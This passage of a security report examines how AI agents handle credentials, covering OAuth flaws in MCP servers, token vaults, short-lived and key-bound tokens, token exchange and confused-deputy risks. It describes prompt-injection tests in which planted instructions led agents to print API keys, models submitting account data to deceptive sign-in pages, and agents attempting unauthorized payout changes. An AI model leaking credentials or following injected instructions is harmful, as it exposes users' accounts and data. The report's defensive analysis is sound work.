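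Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without any authentication, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29.00%) used fixed tokens or API keys. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, so the share that puts anyone at risk is probably much lower than 40%. But one of the sampled servers let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records. The search engines may have missed servers behind firewalls and on private networks.

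The researchers then looked for flaws in servers that use OAuth. They restricted this test to servers with dynamic client registration, which lets a new client register itself automatically instead of having its developer do so in advance. Of the 1,118 servers that advertised this feature, 119 were suitable for a full test. The researchers connected to them with GitHub Copilot in VS Code, recorded the traffic, sent altered requests and checked every suspected flaw by hand. They confirmed 325 flaws, with at least one in every server:

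- 114 servers (95.8%) let an anonymous caller register any redirect address.
- 81 servers (68.1%) accepted requests without PKCE or with a weaker form of it.
- 72 servers (60.5%) did not show the user the redirect address on the consent page.
- 28 servers (23.5%) did not compare the redirect address strictly with the registered one.

These rates apply to the 119 servers, not to MCP servers in general. The 95.8% figure needs particular care, because the researchers selected servers that had dynamic registration. This feature is meant to admit clients that the server has never seen, and an attacker who registers one still has to persuade a user to approve it. The July 2026 revision nevertheless deprecates dynamic registration in favour of a document that each client publishes at its own web address, though servers may keep the old method for compatibility.

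Nearly all of these flaws concern MCP authorization. Of the 119 servers, 81 also obtained access to an outside provider, and 18 of those had a flaw in that part. Twelve required PKCE from the client but did not use it with the provider, and seven let an attacker change a return address hidden in the `state` value. In the flow Zhou and colleagues describe, the server sends the browser to the provider during the client's login, whereas URL mode starts a separate flow after the client has logged in.

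One server in the study gave coding assistants access to software error reports. An attacker could register his own redirect address there, receive a valid client ID and send a user the resulting link. If she approved the request, the server would send the authorization code to the attacker, who could exchange it for an access token and take over her MCP session. If a server with this flaw also held Ana's mail tokens, it would attach them to the attacker's calls, and he could read her mail without getting a token from the mail host.

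## The case for keeping tokens away from the agent

An ordinary mail program keeps its credential in one or two places that the developer chose, but once a token enters an agent's context, nobody can be sure of finding every copy. Telling the model to keep the token secret offers little protection against prompt injection. If the token never enters the model's context or any program the agent runs, no attack can extract it from either, however badly the model behaves.

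Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) make this argument in detail in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They work for Corvic AI, which makes Corvic Security Vault, the token service they tested.

### Five stages from exposure to misuse

Kenney and colleagues divide the path from an exposed credential to a compromised account into five stages. "Custody" in the table means keeping the credential in a central service that makes the agent's calls. The last column goes slightly beyond their verdicts.

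| Stage | What happens | What custody changes |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Someone puts a reusable secret into a prompt, source file, tool definition or MCP configuration | Removes this stage for every secret kept in the service |
| Propagation | Software copies the secret into histories, logs, memory, generated code and error messages | Removes this stage, because there is nothing to copy |
| Trigger | An injected instruction, a malicious tool response or a model error leads to disclosure or misuse | A demand for the secret fails, but a demand for a harmful action may succeed |
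| Execution | The token's permissions allow reading, deleting, publishing or reaching other systems | Nothing |
| Persistence | The token keeps working outside the original agent, user or session | Makes theft from the agent harder, but a token stolen elsewhere still works |

They describe introduction and propagation as "eliminable by construction" and say that custody alone does not address execution or persistence. This seems too pessimistic about persistence, since a thief cannot replay a token he never obtained. Ganesan (2026) objects more narrowly in *Agent Authenticator* that vaults and proxies keep secrets out of the model's context but leave them as bearer tokens. Anyone who gets one from the token service or the provider can still use it.

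Keeping tokens away from the agent also doesn't stop Ana from pasting a key into the chat. Kenney and colleagues recommend that applications detect credential patterns in chat messages, block them and offer the user a connector instead.

### How often agents leak credentials they hold

Many agents still hold their own credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organizations ran agents on shared API keys. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers. It found that 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, which users create by hand at a provider, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

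These credentials can leak before an agent runs. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files. Server documentation often includes instructions to put credentials there. According to Ganesan, 2,117 of the secrets were valid. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that more than 64% of the secrets the company had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026, so old leaks can remain dangerous. That figure is weak evidence about short-lived OAuth access tokens.

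In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied credential leaks from running agents. A skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that a user adds to an agent. The researchers sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on one marketplace, searched them for code or instructions that handled credentials unsafely, and ran 3,156 suspicious ones in isolated containers with fake credentials. Each ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on material containing a planted instruction, such as an order to output the API key.

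The researchers confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Almost half of the sample contained no credential-related terms, and 6% of the remaining skills had confirmed leaks. They judged 83 of the 520 malicious and attributed the leaks in the other 437 to carelessness.

The careless skills had 1,371 flaws, and 1,007 of these (73.5%) exposed credentials in output, mostly through print statements left over from debugging. In conventional software, the printed text appears on the developer's screen, but agent software adds it to the model's context, where an attacker can ask the model for it. One skill for Google Workspace printed both the access token and the refresh token this way.

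This finding weakens the case for products that hide the token from the model but give it to the agent's code, because one careless line of that code can expose the token to the model. The sample function in AWS's preview tutorial printed its access token, which could expose it this way in an agent that returns printed output to the model.

Chen and colleagues say that 466 of the affected skills (89.6%) leaked credentials during normal execution. That figure looks too high by their own classification, because 237 skills leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and were confirmed through the runs with planted instructions. Deleting a leaked credential from the original code was not always enough, because credentials that 107 code repositories had deleted remained in more than 50 independent copies.

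A model that holds a secret also has to judge where it is safe to send it. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) gave seven models invented account details and asked them to sign in at web addresses, half of them deceptive. The rate at which models submitted account data to the deceptive pages ranged from 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. When the task was only to sort an inbox, every model leaked less but also left more genuine requests undone. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, while the share of genuine requests it left undone rose from 6.6% to 88.3%.

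The secrets in this test were passwords and personal records, so the rates do not carry over to OAuth tokens. The researchers also counted an unencrypted page at the correct address as deceptive, and that cue fooled nearly every model more often than any other cue did. But the errors show why letting the model choose the destination is risky. Giving GPT-5-mini the official domain and telling it to compare addresses cut its leak rate from 71.9% to 22.4%. Ordinary code can make the same comparison on every request.

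### What a thief can do with a token

If an attacker steals Ana's access token, he can call the mail host from his own computer, even after she has closed the application, and his requests won't pass through the application or the token service. If he can only influence her assistant, he has to work through its tools and its connection.

| | Attacker holds a bearer token | Attacker influences the agent through a proxied connection |
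|---|---|---|
| Where he can act | From any machine that can reach the provider | Only through the application |
| How long he can act | Until the token expires or someone revokes it | While he can influence the agent and the connection still works |
| What he can request | Anything the token's scopes allow | What the tools offer and the token service permits |
| Who can log the requests | The provider | The application, the token service and the provider |

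The Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 and 2026, one of five incidents that Ganesan reviews, shows how much replaying stolen tokens can add to the damage from an attack. It stole developers' tokens for GitHub and for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, and used them to publish copies of itself in packages the victims maintained. The publishing tokens were long-lived and worked from any machine. In 2025, malicious versions of the software package Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using AI tools already installed there to search for secrets.

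A connection limits an attacker only if the token service has rules to enforce. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment where an audit found credentials scattered across startup scripts and configuration files, some of which any user of the machine could read. The deployment then gave each agent a small proxy that holds the keys. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy but cannot read the keys. The proxy also restricts the rate, destination and size of requests. Even with such limits, an injected instruction may do serious harm in one session.

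### Binding a credential to one host

Token services that make calls for an agent need to control where the credential goes. If an agent could choose any destination for a proxied call, an attacker could have it send a request to their own server and collect the token. Host-bound credential injection prevents this by adding each credential only to requests for the web host it is tied to.

In Corvic's product, the connector stores the host, the secret and the name of the request header for sending it. The agent's code receives only a connector identifier, Corvic's equivalent of a connection identifier. When the code sends a request to the connector's host, software outside the agent's environment adds the header.

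Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes a stricter, open-source version. Each agent runs in a small virtual machine without a network card, so its traffic has to pass through a proxy on the host computer. For a GitHub token the agent sees a placeholder, `tkbox_GH_` followed by 32 random-looking characters, and uses it as if it were the token:

1. The agent puts the placeholder in the `Authorization` header of a request to `api.github.com`.
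2. The proxy checks that the host exactly matches the one the operator chose for this token, with no wildcards.
3. It replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
4. It removes the token from the reply, including encoded forms such as base64, and passes the rest to the agent.

The last step matters because a server may repeat a request's headers in its reply or in an error message. The proxy reads encrypted traffic by using its own certificate authority, which the virtual machine trusts only for the chosen hosts. Where the proxy can read the traffic, it blocks the placeholder if it appears in another header or in a request to another host. The placeholder could still leak over other encrypted connections, but it is useless without the proxy.

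*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) adds a policy check before the substitution, so a gateway supplies the secret only after authorizing the particular call. Host binding alone still lets an agent send any data to an approved host, and Ghosh acknowledges that his system does not check what agents send.

### Two experiments on Corvic's vault

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments inside the isolated Python environment where Corvic runs agents' code. Each experiment used one connector and a fixed set of probes, and the researchers wrote down each probe's expected result in advance.

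The first experiment used a connector for FRED, an economic data service. The code searched for credentials in environment variables, the system file that lists those variables, 12 common file locations and folders where platforms often place secrets. It also tried two internal cloud addresses that can give a program the credentials of the machine it runs on. Then it called FRED, two unrelated APIs and three echo services, which return a copy of each request and so would reveal any token attached to it.

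The second used a GitHub connector. The code requested the current user's account from GitHub without supplying a credential. It also inspected the headers it had prepared, scanned its environment again, and called two echo services and an unrelated API that requires a login.

The agent's code sent GitHub a request without an `Authorization` header, and GitHub still returned the user's account. This positive control showed that Corvic's service could authenticate a call. In the negative controls, the echo services returned no credential and OpenAI's API rejected the request as unauthenticated. The experiment needed the positive control because an environment without network access would also leak nothing, and it needed the negative controls because a service that attached the token to every request would also log in to GitHub.

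The searches found no secret either. None of the 20 environment variables had a suspicious name or contained a recognizable token, none of the 12 file locations existed, and both cloud addresses timed out after six seconds. In total, the researchers scored 16 probes in seven areas:

- host-bound credential injection: five probes
- the process environment: two
- mounted files: two
- disclosure to other hosts: two
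- visibility of the credential to the agent's code: two
- cloud metadata: two
- an authorized call: one

All 16 met their security expectations.

The call to FRED failed, however. FRED requires the key as a parameter in the web address, but the connector's configuration put it in an `Authorization` header, so FRED returned an error saying the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues scored connectors separately on whether they worked and whether they leaked, and they present this failure as evidence that central storage does not guarantee correct configuration.

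The failure also makes the first experiment less informative about secrecy, because FRED would presumably have given the same reply if Corvic had attached no credential. The file searches and cloud address tests were run only in this experiment, so they looked for a credential when no successful call had shown that one was in use. The GitHub experiment is stronger evidence because the service demonstrably used a credential there that the code could not find.

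Sixteen probes of a company's own product, run in its own account, cannot show how often such a system fails. The researchers acknowledge the small sample and list several gaps. They did not test redirects, where a provider's reply sends the caller to another address and carelessly written software may send the token along. They also did not try to capture tokens during an OAuth refresh or test a connector whose configured host had become hostile. Such a host would receive the credential by design. The researchers did not examine how the service encrypts stored tokens or separates its customers, so the result does not show whether tokens could be stolen from the service itself.

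### Scores before and after custody

Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats with and without the vault. They scored each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, so the worst possible score is 25.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---:|---:|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to another host | 20 | 4 |
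| Credential found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with excessive permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Replay of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

These scores are expert judgments, not measurements, so a fall from 25 to 4 does not mean that the vault prevents 84% of incidents. For pasted secrets, the fall also assumes that people use the connector instead of the chat box. The ranking is still plausible. Scores fall most for threats that require a credential within the agent's reach, and least for excessive permissions, because a hidden token can do everything a visible one can. The list omits a break-in at the vault, the risk that central storage is most likely to increase.

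### Tests of similar systems

Research on other systems of this kind supports the basic claim, though again the designers ran the tests themselves. Ghosh reports that Tracekit Box passed all 13 end-to-end checks, in which the proxy supplied a secret to its approved host and blocked it in the wrong header.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) compares a broker with two systems that give the agent its secret directly. With the broker, the agent asks for permission to perform a narrow action, such as a certain type of request to one path on one host, and the broker carries it out. When prompts tried to extract an API key, both other systems exposed it in every trial and the broker never did. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request on a local machine, so speed is not a serious objection.

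These trials used scripted drivers and fixed prompts, so a leak rate of 100% does not predict how often a model in ordinary use would reveal a key. No system leaked its key for SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote machines, even when the agent had direct access to the key. Jin and colleagues also tried to make each system use its credential for a forbidden host, path or command. None did, not even the two without a broker, so these trials cannot show whether a broker prevents misuse.

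## The case for short-lived tokens and a separate identity for the agent

Even if the agent never sees a token, the token can leak when someone breaks into the token service or an application logs a token it has retrieved. The damage depends on how long the token works, what it gives access to and whether a stranger can use it. Some designers therefore want tokens that last minutes, work at one service for one purpose, fail without a matching key and name the agent as the party using them. Naming the agent would let the provider block it without locking Ana out.

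### Vercel's argument against vaults

Vercel, which hosts web applications, released its token service, Vercel Connect, for general use in August 2026. Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko (2026) argue in *The end of credential sprawl for agents* that a vault makes a long-lived token harder to steal but "no less dangerous once stolen". With Connect, the developer's code calls `getToken` when it needs access and receives a short-lived token. Where the provider allows it, the request can limit the token to what the current step needs, such as read-only access to a single GitHub repository.

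This is token retrieval, so the application's code still receives a token and can leak it. A leaked token expires soon, but it works until then.

Zandi and colleagues compare Connect with a stored token that never expires. That describes API keys and personal access tokens better than OAuth access tokens, which usually expire within an hour or two wherever they are stored. Connect also still relies on long-lived credentials. After a user consents once, Connect obtains new tokens for her, so it must store a credential for doing so, normally a refresh token. It also supports services that accept only API keys. Vercel now holds the long-lived credentials instead of the developer, as a vault would.

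Connect improves how the application identifies itself. Vercel gives each deployment a signed identity, which the code presents instead of a stored API key. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) recommends separating a program's identity from its authority to act. One credential proves which program is running, and the system issues authority only after checking the user, the policy and the request. An intruder who can run code inside the deployment can still call `getToken`, but won't find a permanent key to steal.

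### Naming the agent in the token

OAuth has had a way to name both the user and the agent since before the current agent products. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a request that trades one token for another at an authorization server. Suppose Ana's employer runs both her assistant and her mail service and uses one authorization server for them. To read her mail, the assistant sends that server:

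- a `subject_token`, which identifies Ana
- an `actor_token`, which identifies the agent
- the address of the mail service, as the `resource`
- the `scope` it wants, here `mail.read`

The server checks both tokens and the company's policy. It may then return an access token in the form of a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of statements called claims. Decoded, the claims might look like this:

```
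{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://mail.example.com",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791363900,
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/mail-assistant" },
  "scope": "mail.read"
}
```

The `sub` claim names Ana, whose authority the token carries, and the `act` claim names the agent using it. Only the mail service in `aud` should accept the token. `iat` and `exp` are in seconds, so this token lasts five minutes.

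If the assistant sends no `actor_token`, the server can only issue an impersonation token, which has no `act` claim, so the mail service can't distinguish the agent's request from one made by Ana. Jones and colleagues contrast this with delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and acts as Ana's representative. With delegation, the mail service could let Ana delete her mailbox but refuse the same request from her agent. Its logs could also record both Ana and the agent, which South considers essential for tracing an action to its origin.

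Even in ordinary OAuth, the authorization server can identify which client received each token and record that client in a `client_id` claim. But one client may run hundreds of agents, and only the `act` claim would distinguish them. When an agent uses Ana's own browser session, the provider can't detect the agent at all, because the requests look like hers.

An agent may pass part of a task to another agent, which exchanges the token again. The new `act` claim names the second agent and contains the first agent's claim. Jones and colleagues require services to base access decisions only on the current actor and to treat earlier actors as information. A mail service that follows the standard therefore cannot refuse a request on the grounds that an untrusted agent handled the task two steps earlier. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along such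 a chain trace it back to the user.

Token exchange can also produce broad tokens. If a client lists several scopes and several services in one request, it requests every scope at every service. Two scopes and three services make six permissions, some of which the task may not need.

### Tying a token to a key

A five-minute bearer token still works for anyone who copies it within those five minutes. A sender-constrained token works only for a client that can prove it holds a particular cryptographic key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, standardized one way of doing this:

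1. The client creates a private key and a matching public key. When it requests a token, it signs a short proof with the private key.
2. The authorization server ties the access token to the public key.
3. For each call, the client signs a new proof that covers the request method, the address, the time and a hash of the token.
4. The resource server checks that the proof fits the request and that its key matches the token.

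Someone who finds the token in a log cannot sign a proof. If they have also copied a proof, they can only repeat the same kind of request to the same address for a short time, and a server that keeps a record of used proofs will reject the repeated request.

Mutual TLS also ties a token to its client, but through the encrypted connection. The client presents a certificate when it connects, and the server accepts the token only over a connection made with that certificate. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) points out that proxies and load balancers often end one encrypted connection and start another, so the service behind them no longer receives the client's certificate. DPoP still works in this case because the client sends its proof with the request.

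WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) describes token theft as "a non-event" once DPoP protects the tokens. That is true of a token copied from a log, but not if the attacker controls the machine that holds the key. Surapani and colleagues add that a proof shows who holds the key, not whether the user authorized the action. An agent will therefore still sign its requests correctly when it is under an outsider's influence.

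If a token service holds the key, it has to call the provider itself, because the application could not use a retrieved token without the key. If the application holds the key, it can call the provider directly, but an agent that can run commands on the same server may be able to use the key too.

### How much a stolen token exposes

Suppose a thief steals a token at a random moment in its lifetime and can copy ten messages a second. The 90-day lifetime below is an assumption, since each provider sets its own.

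| Stolen credential | Longest exposure | Average exposure | Most messages he can copy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Five-minute access token | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 3,000 |
| One-hour access token | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 36,000 |
| Refresh token valid for 90 days | 2,160 hours | 1,080 hours | The whole mailbox and all new mail |

A thief would need about 33 minutes to copy a mailbox of 20,000 messages. A new one-hour token lasts long enough for that, while a five-minute token would let him copy at most 15% of the mailbox. The refresh token lasts 90 days, which is 2,160 times as long as a one-hour token. If the provider restarts the 90 days at each use, the thief's access has no fixed end. He should also need the client secret to use the refresh token, but a token service holds that too, so one break-in might expose both.

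Short token lifetimes help most when a leak goes unnoticed for a while. A thief who reads yesterday's logs finds only expired access tokens, whereas an API key that leaked years ago may still work. Short lifetimes help much less against an intruder who stays inside the application, because the intruder can request a new token whenever the old one expires.

A short lifetime also does little to stop a single harmful request. If the token allows sending mail, the agent can send a message with Ana's bank correspondence attached in less than a second. South describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of calls within seconds, and suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows as well as its lifetime. Surapani and colleagues note that token lifetimes rarely match the length of tasks. A token can remain valid after the agent has finished, or expire halfway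 through.

Short-lived tokens also have drawbacks. An agent that runs all day needs 288 five-minute tokens instead of 24 one-hour tokens, and a short outage at the token service will stop it sooner. Vercel charges Pro plan customers $3 per 1,000 token requests. If every renewal counted as one request, a connection in constant use would cost about $26 a month with five-minute tokens and about $2 with one-hour tokens.

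### Standards for agent identity

An `act` claim is useful only if the name in it refers to one agent and the agent can prove that the name is its own. Kasselman and colleagues propose to treat an agent as a workload, the usual term for a running program that must identify itself to other programs. Each agent gets one stable identifier and short-lived credentials tied to a cryptographic key. They call static API keys an antipattern because such keys do not identify anyone, usually last a long time and are hard to replace.

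The example token's identifier follows SPIFFE, an existing naming standard for workloads. SPIRE, the main software that implements it, inspects a program before issuing it a credential. According to Otsuka and colleagues, SPIRE can check the account the program runs under and a fingerprint of its software package, so another program on the same machine cannot get the agent's credential just by requesting it. They report that the payments company Block uses SPIFFE and OAuth together in production.

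This works well where one organization controls the machines. An outside mail host cannot inspect the computer on which Ana's assistant runs, so it has to decide whether to trust whoever did. The credential also identifies the program but does not guarantee its behaviour, which may change after the agent reads a malicious email even though its identity stays the same.

The standards are still unfinished. Kasselman and colleagues wrote their proposal as an individual draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and by 9 September 2026 a working group had adopted it and replaced it with its own draft. The proposal combines existing standards rather than creating a new protocol. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) finds that OAuth still lacks a consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across different kinds of token. Without one, services that read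 an `act` claim may each interpret it differently.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth, published South's paper. South wants to replace impersonation with tokens that name both the user and the agent, and warns that vendors are already building agent identity systems that do not work together.

### Access between one company's applications

Many companies use an identity provider, a central system that signs employees in to all their applications. Because those applications already trust it, it can also approve access between them. An IETF draft called Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, which Okta markets as Cross App Access, uses token exchange for this purpose:

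1. Ana signs in to the assistant through the company's identity provider.
2. The assistant asks the identity provider for a signed statement addressed to the company's document service.
3. The identity provider checks whether company policy allows this and issues the statement.
4. The assistant presents the statement to the document service's authorization server and receives an access token.

Ana sees no separate consent screen, because an administrator has made the decision for her. The assistant can repeat the exchange when it needs another token, so nobody has to store a long-lived refresh token for each service. If the company disables Ana's account, the identity provider refuses the next request.

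The exchange works only if both applications support it and trust the same identity provider. It would not give the assistant access to Ana's private mailbox, because her employer has no authority there. South finds that current OAuth methods work well inside one organization but leave gaps when agents move between organizations.

### Ending access

Deleting a connection and revoking access at the provider have different effects. When Ana deletes the connection, the token service stops using or releasing her tokens. Any copies elsewhere still work unless the service also asks the mail host to revoke them. When Ana withdraws access on the mail host's settings page, the host stops accepting the refresh token, including stolen copies.

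An access token that the host has already issued may still work after both steps. Some providers look up each token in their records, so a revocation takes effect immediately. Others check only the signature and expiry time, which is faster but leaves a revoked token working until it expires. Suppose the application retrieves a one-hour token at 10:00. Ana deletes the connection at 10:10 and revokes access at the mail host at 10:15. If the host checks only the signature and expiry time, the application's copy works until 11:00. A five-minute token issued just before she deleted the connection would have expired by 10:15. For this reason, Kasselman and colleagues present short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation.

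Jones and colleagues explain that exchanging one token for another creates no lasting link between them, so cancelling the first does not automatically cancel the second. Some newer token formats let an agent make a narrower copy for another agent without contacting the issuer, and the issuer may not know which copies exist. South calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved".

### When an employee leaves

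If Ana leaves her job, the company will normally disable her account at its identity provider, so she can no longer sign in. Her agent may continue to work, because renewing an access token does not require her to sign in. An outside project tracker may accept the agent's refresh token for months if it receives no notice of her departure.

| Event | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ana deletes the connection | The token service's use of her tokens | Copies of her tokens held elsewhere |
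| Ana revokes access at the provider | The refresh token | Access tokens already issued, until they expire |
| The company disables her account | New sign-ins by Ana | Connections to services that the company has not notified |

Companies can automate part of this with SCIM, a standard that lets an identity provider create, change or remove accounts in other applications. South describes a draft extension that gives each agent its own record, with an owner and group memberships, so that an administrator can remove the agent as well as the employee. Another standard, the Shared Signals Framework, lets organizations notify one another of security events in near real time. A service that receives a notification still has to cancel the tokens it has issued.

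Removing Ana's access can also stop a team's work if the team relies on an agent that uses her connection. South recommends planning for a change of owner and not tying an agent to one employee's account. A new owner cannot simply inherit a token with Ana in the `sub` claim, so either a colleague has to consent again or the agent needs its own permissions.

Surapani and colleagues advise keeping the agent's record after revoking its access, so that investigators can work out what it did. They also warn about unregistered agents. If Ana connected a personal assistant to the company's files, the company's token service would have no connection to delete, so an administrator would have to find and revoke the grant at the file service.

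### What providers support

Ana's token service cannot add these protections to her mail host's tokens. The host decides how long its tokens last, whether they name an agent and whether they require a key. API Evangelist, a site that tracks web APIs, suggests checking whether a provider supports mutual TLS or signed requests and whether it can issue a token limited to the user who delegated access. The site says that few providers pass any of its checks but gives no count. Support is more likely in banking. South says that FAPI, a security profile for high-risk interfaces such as bank transfers, requires sender-constrained tokens.

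For most connections, then, the token service still has to store an ordinary refresh token and send ordinary bearer tokens to the provider. But the agent can prove its identity to the token service with a stronger credential, one that is short-lived and tied to a key, and the service can then make the call with the provider's token. Kasselman and colleagues allow this kind of exchange for older systems, and South describes a gateway that trades a detailed agent token for a plain API key. The token service's logs will then show which agent made the call, although the provider's logs will show only the client.

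The remaining refresh token stays exposed the longest, and the service can protect it only by keeping it hidden. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model access to any credential, however briefly it lasts, so they don't treat short lifetimes as a substitute for hiding credentials either.

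## The case that permission to act matters more than possession of the token

Hiding Ana's token limits what an outsider can steal, but if he can steer her agent, he can still use its connection to her mailbox without holding the token.

Designers who hold this view want a check at each tool call. Surapani and colleagues ask whether the right person authorized this particular action for this task, not whether the agent holds a credential. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes extraction, in which an attacker obtains the secret or something derived from it that the provider accepts, from misuse, in which the attacker causes an operation the user never authorized. The paper compares four vaults and credential proxies using public documentation. Two fully kept the secret from a compromised agent, but none tied the user's authorization to a specific operation. That gap is real,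 although the criteria come from the paper's own protocol, which therefore scores best.

### Hardy's compiler

The problem is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file called `(SYSX)STAT`, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory, SYSX. That directory also held the billing records, `(SYSX)BILL`. One user gave `(SYSX)BILL` as the name of the debugging file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

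No password leaked. The user supplied a name, and the compiler supplied the permission.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but someone with rights to that directory might make a legitimate request. It could refuse `(SYSX)BILL`, but then it would need a new rule for every sensitive file. He concludes that the compiler "serves two masters". It had the user's authority for the debugging output and its own license for the statistics, but could not specify which one it was using. A new system call let programs choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more.

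| Hardy's compiler | Ana's agent |
|---|---|
| The user who typed the file name | The sender of an email that the model reads |
| The home files license | The application's API key and the connection it opens |
| `(SYSX)STAT`, which the compiler needed | Today's unread mail, which Ana asked about |
| `(SYSX)BILL` | Her bank correspondence |
| The file name | The inputs of the tool call |
| The operating system, which checked the compiler's license | The token service and mail host, which check the API key and the token |

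The agent is in one way harder to fix than the compiler, because a model's tool call carries no record of whether Ana's request or the stranger's email prompted it. The compiler's code handled the two files separately, so a programmer could in principle have used a different permission for each.

Definitions of the confused deputy differ on whose permission matters. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) compares the agent's permissions with those of the signed-in user who started the task. In its example, an employee gets everyone's salaries by asking an agent that can read a personnel database the employee can't. A stranger's email that steers Ana's agent would not count as a confused deputy attack under this definition, because Ana is allowed to read and forward her own mail. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) requires only that a request from someone without a privilege led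 the deputy to use it, which covers the stranger's email if it counts as a request. Checking the signed-in user's permissions would stop the salary request but not the email attack.

### When a connection identifier works as a credential

*Proof-of-Continuity* describes token systems by the rule "possession implies usability". The same rule can be used to test whether a connection identifier is a credential. If someone can open Ana's mailbox just by presenting `conn-82`, the identifier is a credential for that person. Whether presenting it is enough depends on what the surrounding software adds to the request.

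A stranger who learns the connection identifier `conn-82` cannot use it without the application's API key. But the key identifies the developer, so it does not protect one user of the application from another. The protection also depends on the service isolating its customers from one another, and Luo and colleagues identified confused-deputy threats between customers at eight services.

Suppose the mail tool has a `connection_id` input and the application accepts whatever the model puts there. The application adds its API key to every call, so anyone who can influence the model can use a connection without the key by supplying an identifier such as `conn-82`. The identifier therefore works as a credential within this application. A long random identifier would be hard to guess, but it could still appear in a log or a shared conversation.

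Letting the model supply a user ID instead is usually worse, because few people treat user IDs as secret and many IDs are email addresses. Auth0's *Handling Third-Party Access Tokens Securely in AI Agents* shows such an interface, `getAccessTokenForUser({userId: user.id, provider: 'github'})`, and warns that a small coding mistake or tricking the agent could expose another user's token. Auth0 sells an alternative, and the interface is safer than the warning suggests if ordinary code takes `user.id` from the session, though much more dangerous if the model fills it in.

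The safest arrangement takes the user's identity from the authenticated session and gives the model no way to change it. The tool has no input for a user or a connection, so nothing the model writes can select someone else's mailbox. In Auth0's version, the developer names only the connector, and the token service verifies the user from proof of her login. If the application instead looks up a connection identifier such as `conn-82` and presents its own API key, the service has to trust the lookup, and an intruder on the application's server could name any user. An overnight job may have no browser session, so the application has to record whose job it is when the user schedules it.

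*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three popular agent frameworks: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three restrict which tools a model can call, but by default they leave developers to check whether the values in a call are permitted. In a test against a mock payment system, LangChain ran a scripted call that changed a merchant's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. Because the call was scripted, the test doesn't measure how often models produce such calls. In a companion benchmark with planted instructions, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models.

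### Two users of one agent

Suppose Ana and Ben use the same assistant at work. Ana's mailbox is `conn-82` and Ben's is `conn-91`. Last week the assistant saved `conn-82` in a shared project note. Ben now asks for the landlord's invoice, the assistant reads the note, and the model emits:

`{"tool": "search_mail", "connection_id": "conn-82", "query": "invoice landlord"}`

1. The application checks that the tool exists and that `connection_id` is a string.
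2. It sends the request to the token service with its API key.
3. The token service finds that `conn-82` belongs to this application and attaches Ana's access token.
4. The mail host accepts the token and returns Ana's messages.
5. The application shows them to Ben.

Nobody attacked the system, every check passed, and neither Ben nor the model saw a token. The mail host's log shows an ordinary request for Ana's mail. The outcome depends on what the application lets the model choose:

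| What the tool accepts | What the model supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any connection identifier | `conn-82` | Ana's mailbox opens |
| Any user ID | `ana-417` | Ana's mailbox opens |
| A connection identifier that the application checks against Ben's session | `conn-82` | The application refuses |
| Only a search query | `invoice landlord` | Ben's mailbox opens |

Removing the identifier from the tool is simplest, but a checked identifier is useful if the model has to choose between two mailboxes that belong to Ben. If Ana and Ben both write to the assistant in a group chat, the application has to identify the user from the message that started the task, because the conversation belongs to both of them.

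### Separating the name from the permission

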